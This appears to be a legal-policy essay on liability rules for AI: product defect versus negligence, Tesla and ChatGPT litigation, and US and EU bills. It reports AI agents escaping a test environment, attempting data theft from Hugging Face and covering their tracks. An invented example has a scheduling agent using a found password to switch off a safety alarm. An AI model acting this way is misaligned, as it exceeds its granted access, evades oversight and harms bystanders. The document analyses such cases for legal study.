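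The statute does not create liability, so a claimant still has to prove a defect or carelessness. The defendant keeps its other defences, including causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did, but not that the model is responsible because it acted on its own. Judges will have to tell these two arguments apart, though the evidence for them may be identical.

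### Verdicts, rulings and allegations

Few cases about AI or similar software have reached a jury, and only one of the verdicts here rests on strict liability.

| Case | Stage reached | What a court or jury has decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Settlement, January 2026 | Product and negligence claims could continue; no finding of defect or carelessness |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Verdict, August 2025; appeal pending in July 2026 | Strict liability for a defective design and inadequate warnings |
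| Los Angeles social media trial | Verdict, March 2026 | Negligence, including failure to warn |
| Coordinated ChatGPT cases | Before trial, December 2026 | Neither strict liability nor negligence |
| *Florida v. OpenAI* | Complaint, June 2026 | Neither strict liability nor negligence |

*Benavides* concerned Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In April 2019 George McGee was using it in a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and struck a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it.

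The claimants argued that Tesla should have kept drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and monitored their attention better. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the system's speed control by keeping his foot on the accelerator. The jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it.

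The driver, McGee, was careless, which reduced Tesla's share of the compensation but did not excuse the design. The alternative designs were a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot and a better check on whether they were watching the road. The claimants did not have to show how Tesla could have trained Autopilot better, or why its software failed to recognise the end of the road. Developers of chatbots can expect similar claims.

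Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026, business groups filed a brief urging the court to reject a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). This is partly the argument from industry custom that Toyota made in *Kim*.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, and the attorneys general of Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensation, so that limit would be about $128 million.

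The Los Angeles verdict on Instagram and YouTube concerned negligence, not strict product liability. A young woman known in public as Kaley said that the platforms had addicted her as a child and caused depression and anxiety. In 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases, had ruled that claims like hers could not proceed in strict liability because the platforms did not fit the law of products. She let negligence claims continue and held that Section 230 did not bar them, since they concerned the platforms' features and not particular posts. A month later, a federal judge in California decided the product question differently, comparing some features to tangible goods. Kuhl ruled on Meta's attempt to end Kaley's case without a trial in November 2025 (Los Angeles County Superior Court, *Minute Order*, 2025), and the case went to trial early the next year.

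The jurors answered yes to every question about negligence and failure to warn, each time by ten votes to two (Good Morning America, 2026). They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). One juror said afterwards, "We wanted them to feel it," and Meta and Google both promised to appeal (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). The day before the verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from predators.

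Kaley's claim was for negligence, so the companies' conduct was properly at issue. The verdict shows that jurors will blame harm on an app's design, but it does not make the app a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should treat platform features as products, and says the courts have not yet settled the question.

The ChatGPT cases may force a decision on whether ChatGPT is a product. The San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought twelve suits against OpenAI together in February. OpenAI supported this, while the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, opposed it. By 1 December there were 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most include claims of strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT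 is a service, and Focal News reported that this question was still central to the cases.

The petition that led to the coordination describes ChatGPT as unreasonably dangerous and also accuses OpenAI of releasing it without reasonable safety testing. The testing allegation concerns how OpenAI decided to release it, so it belongs to the negligence claims. The families do not need it to prove that the design was defective. If Judge Ethan Schulman accepts that ChatGPT is a service, the testing allegation will become central, and OpenAI will be able to answer it with evidence of how carefully it tested.

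Some newer claims will also test Conway's distinction between an app and its ideas. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son, Mathias, died by suicide in April 2026. Habib alleges that ChatGPT introduced his son to dark philosophical ideas unprompted, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias mentioned suicide. The allegation about philosophy comes close to a complaint about a book, but OpenAI could have built a feature to respond to mentions of suicide, and an expert could test it.

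Other claims are brought on behalf of people who never used the program. In one of the coordinated suits, the estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. The son's estate has a separate suit in federal court, which is going ahead, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Strict liability can protect bystanders as well as users, so if ChatGPT is a product, Adams's estate does not lose merely because she was not a user. It would still have to prove that a defect in the design caused her son to kill her.

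Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI when Uthmeier filed a complaint on 1 June 2026, five weeks before he asked the appeals court to overturn the Tesla verdict. The complaint also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its ten counts include strict liability, negligence, gross negligence, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was dangerous and released it anyway to win the AI race. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties and a court order that would, among other things, stop OpenAI collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

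OpenAI's knowledge and motives matter to the claims of deception and gross negligence, and Florida will presumably seek internal documents as evidence of both. The state could argue the strict liability count without addressing OpenAI's motives, but it would have to persuade a Florida court that ChatGPT is a product and show what was wrong with its design.

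## Proposed liability rules for AI

Legislators can decide whether an AI system is a product without waiting for the courts, and some have drafted bills that would do so. Other proposals would make developers liable without proof of a defect, make them liable only if they were careless, or exempt them if they followed an approved process. A developer's careful reasoning could therefore be irrelevant or a complete defence, depending on the proposal.

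### Bills that treat AI as a product

The AI LEAD Act would make every AI system a product under federal law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It went to the Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI LEAD Act*, lists it as still there. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

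Under the text of U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), an injured person can win by proving any one of four things, together with causation:

- the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design
- it failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings
- the system did not live up to an express promise
- the system was "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" in a foreseeable use or misuse.

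A developer can defeat the two negligence claims by showing that it reasoned carefully, but this is no defence to a claim of defective condition. For that claim, the bill follows section 402A and holds the developer liable even if it "exercised all possible care".

The bill leaves unclear what a claimant must prove about a bad design. It borrows section 2(b)'s requirements of foreseeable risk and a reasonable alternative, with an exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs, but applies them to the negligence claim. A claimant without an alternative would presumably allege a defective condition instead, and the developer would reply that the requirements apply to every design claim. If courts agreed, the bill would add little to negligence law for most designs.

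The definition of "design" is more helpful because it covers the choice of training data, testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the system. A developer could hardly argue that surprising behaviour was not part of the design. Bexis (2025), on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. This omission matters less for software, since every copy of a model normally has the same faults.

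The bill also covers financial and reputational harm, which the new European product directive does not. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it would apply to lawsuits filed after enactment even if the harm happened earlier, which raises concerns about fairness. Compensation for past harm may be worthwhile, but it cannot encourage developers to take precautions in systems they have already released.

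Two state bills cover only chatbots. New Jersey's A5607 reached the state Assembly on 5 October 2026. A committee approved it on 19 October and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, according to *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Supporters say A5607 is based on the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill that EPIC wrote with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. The model bill declares chatbots to be products and sets liability rules for the injuries they cause. If A5607 only places chatbots under New Jersey's existing product law, a developer could still argue that no practical and feasible alternative design existed.

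Illinois's HB5044, which Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz introduced in February 2026, might go further. PolicyRisk's *CHATBOT PROVIDER-LIABILITY* lists it as in committee. The synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026) would make a provider liable for "any injury" its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care. Read literally, this would be absolute liability, because the user would not have to prove a defect. But the synopsis also compares these claims to other product liability actions, which do require proof of a defect. A court would have to decide which part of the synopsis reflects the rule.

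### Liability for dangerous activities

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that liability for some AI harms should not require a defect. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that courts treat developing and deploying some advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. American courts generally apply this category to uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care.

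Weil objects to negligence mainly because it directs courts to a particular precaution the developer failed to take. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful system reliably safe, there may be no such precaution, and the victims will lose. The developer would also have no legal reason to consider whether it should build the system at all. Weil would apply strict liability only when the harm comes from the danger that makes the activity abnormal, such as a system pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

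He also proposes punitive damages for risks of harm too large for anyone to compensate. Suppose an agent's misbehaviour causes $3 million of harm, and experts think the same misbehaviour had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The court would add $10 million to the award. Over 10,000 such accidents the additions would come to $100 billion, so the developer would pay for the disaster in advance. But the probability is hard to estimate. At one in 1,000 the addition would be $100 million, and a jury would have little evidence for choosing between the figures. Legislators would probably also have to change the law, because most states require proof of malice or something like it for punitive damages.

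On 7 October 2026 Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to her press release, carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers for harm caused by their AI agents. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care.

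### Reasonable care and the hacking agents

Trahan's draft followed a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside organisations. In one, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks (葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Their target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 September 2026, a Senate homeland security subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on how to respond. Hawley summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

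His own bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is milder. Sponsored with the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, it would amend the main federal hacking statute. According to 葉's report, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that users would be liable for reckless deployment. A developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable, whatever damage its agent caused. Murphy's press release of 1 October, also on Targeted News Service, describes the bill as announced, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the senators have introduced it.

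One reason for the bill is that the existing statute requires proof of intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that this standard was written for human offenders and urged them to adopt strict liability for developers. Weil has also warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "yet no one could be liable under current law".

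The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that AI programs act on behalf of people but have no intentions of their own. A rule that depends on intention could therefore let companies escape liability by using a program instead of an employee. Ayres and Balkin would hold programs to objective standards, which in practice means holding the people and companies that design, deploy and use them to those standards. American defamation law, for example, requires a politician to prove that a speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This rule protects people from being frightened into silence. Because a program cannot be frightened, Ayres and Balkin would compare its false statement to the failure of a badly designed product.

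The argument rules out the defence that nobody meant any harm, but it leaves open whether negligence or strict liability should apply, since both are objective standards.

The other Republicans at the hearing mostly worried about falling behind China. The White House also opposes new rules, though it has expressed support for lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". That argument gives little reason to leave the law unchanged if Ohm and Weil are right that the creators may not be liable at present.

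Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, also relies on reasonable care. It would impose a duty on developers and the businesses that deploy their systems to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Under such a rule, testing records become the developer's main evidence. Lawyers already advise companies to document their risk assessments, for example in JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges*.

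### Europe's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have kept the fault standard, so a claimant would still have had to show that a company had breached a duty of care. Courts could then have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. They could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

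The parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over AI liability rules in a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that would also cover testing and development. She said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act and needed less regulation.

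The new product directive already covers software much as it covers chargers, so the charger does not illustrate the gap well. The directive entitles people to compensation for injuries and certain losses from products on the market. It does not compensate a company like Hugging Face, and an agent that escapes during testing is not yet on the market. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, similarly told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that European businesses lack full protection when large companies run experiments that cause harm.

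Kokalari's reply does not fill this gap, since the AI Act lets regulators fine a developer but does not compensate victims. Some of her own side seem to agree, as Uuk counts the German centre-right MEP Axel Voss among those who have pointed to gaps in the law. Reviving the old directive would help victims who can show that the developer was careless, but not those hurt by an agent whose developer was careful.

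### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a developer that has followed a specified process, even if its product is dangerous. This is the opposite of strict product liability. Viscusi's proposal to protect companies' honest risk analyses was a limited safe harbour, because it restricted how claimants could use the analysis but did not limit the claim itself.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a broader bill in June 2025 on AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use in their work. It would protect developers that publish information about how their systems work, and leave the professionals responsible for the advice they give. NBC News reported that the protection would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct, and that the bill would not apply to self-driving cars. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would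 have let a developer use certification by a state-approved private body as a defence to injury claims.

Ayres and Balkin suggest something similar for copyright. Courts would ask whether the company had taken a set of reasonable steps to reduce copying, rather than decide in every case whether an AI system's output copied a protected work. If the company had taken those steps, its use of the works would be lawful.

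A safe harbour protects developers from liability if they take approved steps. It is attractive when those steps are known to work, but the steps for new AI systems are often unproven, and developers have no legal reason to do more than take those steps. The AI LEAD Act is more cautious. Like the Restatement (Third), it treats compliance with safety rules only as evidence that a product is not defective.

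| Proposal | Does reasonable care protect the developer? | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | From negligence claims, but not from a claim of defective condition | Senate committee |
| New Jersey A5607 | No | Assembly Appropriations Committee, since October 2026 |
| Illinois HB5044 | No | House committee |
| CLAIM Act | No | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Yes, if its safeguards were reasonable | Announced October 2026 |
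| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Yes | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| Lummis's bill | Yes, if it has also published the required information | Introduced June 2025 |

### One accident under four rules

In an invented case, a developer sells an AI agent that schedules deliveries. It tests the agent for eight months and pays outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour, but they find none. A haulage company then uses the agent. When a cold store's temperature alarm holds up a shipment of cooked chicken, the agent finds the store's password in an old email, logs in and switches the alarm off. The chicken spoils, and 60 people fall ill and lose $3 million between them.

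Engineers later work out that a simple check, making the agent ask a person before using a password nobody had given it, would have prevented the accident. Over the product's life the check would cost $1 million, including delays for customers, and it would have prevented no other harm.

| Rule | What the victims must prove, besides their losses and causation | Effect of the eight months of testing | Who probably bears the $3 million |
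|---|---|---|---|
| Product defect, on *Barker*'s terms | Nothing more; the developer must justify the design | None | The developer |
| Dangerous activity | Deploying such an agent is abnormally dangerous, and that danger caused the illness | None | The developer, if the court accepts the classification |
| Negligence | A reasonable developer would have added the check or tested differently | Strong evidence of care | The victims |
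| Safe harbour | The developer did not follow the approved process, or was reckless | A complete defence, if it matches the approved process | The victims |

The first result would be less certain under Section 2(b) or the AI LEAD Act's design claim, because both count only foreseeable risks. Nobody had foreseen an agent taking a password from an old email, although developers know that agents sometimes misuse the access they find. The victims could also sue the haulage company, but they would have to show that the company had been careless in supervising an agent with a good safety record.

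If no check could have stopped the agent without making it useless, the victims would lose the defect claim as well. The developer would then be liable only under the rule for dangerous activities. If an outside expert had seen the agent steal a password during testing and the developer had released the agent anyway, the victims would have a good claim in negligence too, and a safe harbour that excludes recklessness might not protect the developer.

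### Harms larger than the developer

All of these rules assume that the developer can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell analysed what happens when it cannot. A company that can lose no more than its assets has no financial reason to avoid harm beyond that amount.

Suppose a developer has $1 billion and its system has a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. For $15 million it could reduce the chance to 1%, which would save $100 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $20 million in damages without the precaution, because it can pay at most $1 billion. With the precaution, it expects to pay $10 million in damages plus the $15 million cost, a total of $25 million, so it doesn't take the precaution. Under a negligence rule that works perfectly, a developer that takes the precaution owes no damages, so it spends the $15 million to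 avoid an expected $20 million in damages.

Shavell showed that strict liability fails sooner than negligence as a company's assets shrink, which is a serious argument for keeping a fault standard. In the example, strict liability works only if the developer has at least $1.5 billion, while negligence works from $750 million. But the argument depends on victims being able to prove carelessness. If they have only a 40% chance of proving it, negligence fails too, because a careless developer expects to pay $8 million instead of $20 million.

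Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive to take precautions under strict liability. If the developer had to insure the whole $10 billion, a fair premium would be $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it, so the developer would spend the $15 million to take it. This works only if the insurer can check whether the developer has taken the precaution. Otherwise, careful and careless developers pay the same premium and the incentive disappears. It may also be hard to find an insurer for a risk with no history, for the reasons Wade gave about unknowable dangers.

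Under the AI LEAD Act, a business that deploys an AI system can be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach. This gives businesses a reason to avoid developers that could not pay for an accident, but it is only a partial remedy because many small businesses could not pay for one either.

### Misuse and open-weight models

Sometimes an agent causes harm by following a criminal's instructions. A "light-touch" federal framework described by The Fulcrum would not hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools. This seems fair when a few people abuse a general tool in ways nobody could stop, but it is less fair when the developer could have blocked the misuse cheaply, because the criminal will often be impossible to find or unable to pay. In a statement to senators, the Institute for Law & AI argued that existing law will do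 too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse. The AI LEAD Act takes a middle position by covering misuse that was reasonably foreseeable.

Open-weight models complicate liability rules. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards. The developer can't repair a copy after release or see what people do with it. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that the models strengthen defences and increase transparency.

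Under the AI LEAD Act, a company that publishes a model under a licence allowing people to change it may remain strictly liable for a version whose safeguards someone else removed. The bill exempts developers from strict liability for harm caused solely by another person's substantial modification, but its definition of that term covers only changes that the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate. The licence authorises many changes, and the company can anticipate more. Unlike the European directive, the bill also has no exception for volunteers in its definition of a developer.

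Under the rule for developers outside the court's reach, an American company that builds its service on a Chinese open-weight model could be liable as if it had designed the model. That would protect the company's customers but make free foreign models much more expensive to use than they look.

### The case for keeping a fault standard

The trade association NetChoice (2026) opposed the Illinois bill in testimony in May, arguing that AI systems are not products and that fraud and negligence law already hold bad actors responsible "without punishing responsible developers". The second argument treats compensation as punishment, although holding a developer strictly liable does not imply wrongdoing.

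A better economic argument for fault-based liability is that strict liability can drive socially beneficial AI systems off the market. Suppose a system earns its developer $20 million more than it costs to run, brings $50 million of benefits to people who never pay for it, and causes $30 million of harm that no precaution could prevent. Society gains $40 million overall, but a developer that has to pay for all the harm loses $10 million and withdraws the system. Under a negligence or defect rule, the developer would owe nothing and keep the system running, though the people it harmed would bear their own losses.

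This argument applies mainly to Weil's rule, and it is stronger when a system brings larger benefits to people who don't pay for it. Medical research may benefit such people greatly, while an agent that schedules deliveries mostly benefits its paying customers. The argument doesn't help a developer that left out a precaution worth its cost, because adding the precaution would make the system more valuable to society.

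Critics also fear that liability will slow American developers. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Evidence from medical devices suggests that lawsuits can delay new products, though the delayed products may be safer. But this evidence concerns lawsuits in general, so it does not show that strict liability would delay AI products more than negligence would.

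Even people who want less regulation of AI often want to keep ordinary tort law. Dean Ball's draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), combined a three-year "national learning period", meant to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules, with provisions to reinforce the common law. Judges can adapt the common law to particular accidents, but only after somebody has been hurt.

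Courts may not be able to judge AI designs well enough, which is a problem for a fault standard as much as for a defect rule. In a negligence case about the delivery agent, a jury would have to decide what tests a reasonable developer would have run on a kind of system that had existed for a few months. In a defect case, it would only have to decide whether the password check was worth $1 million. Under Weil's rule, the jury would not have to answer either question, but a judge would first have to decide which AI systems are abnormally dangerous, and the developers of those systems would have good reason to dispute that decision.
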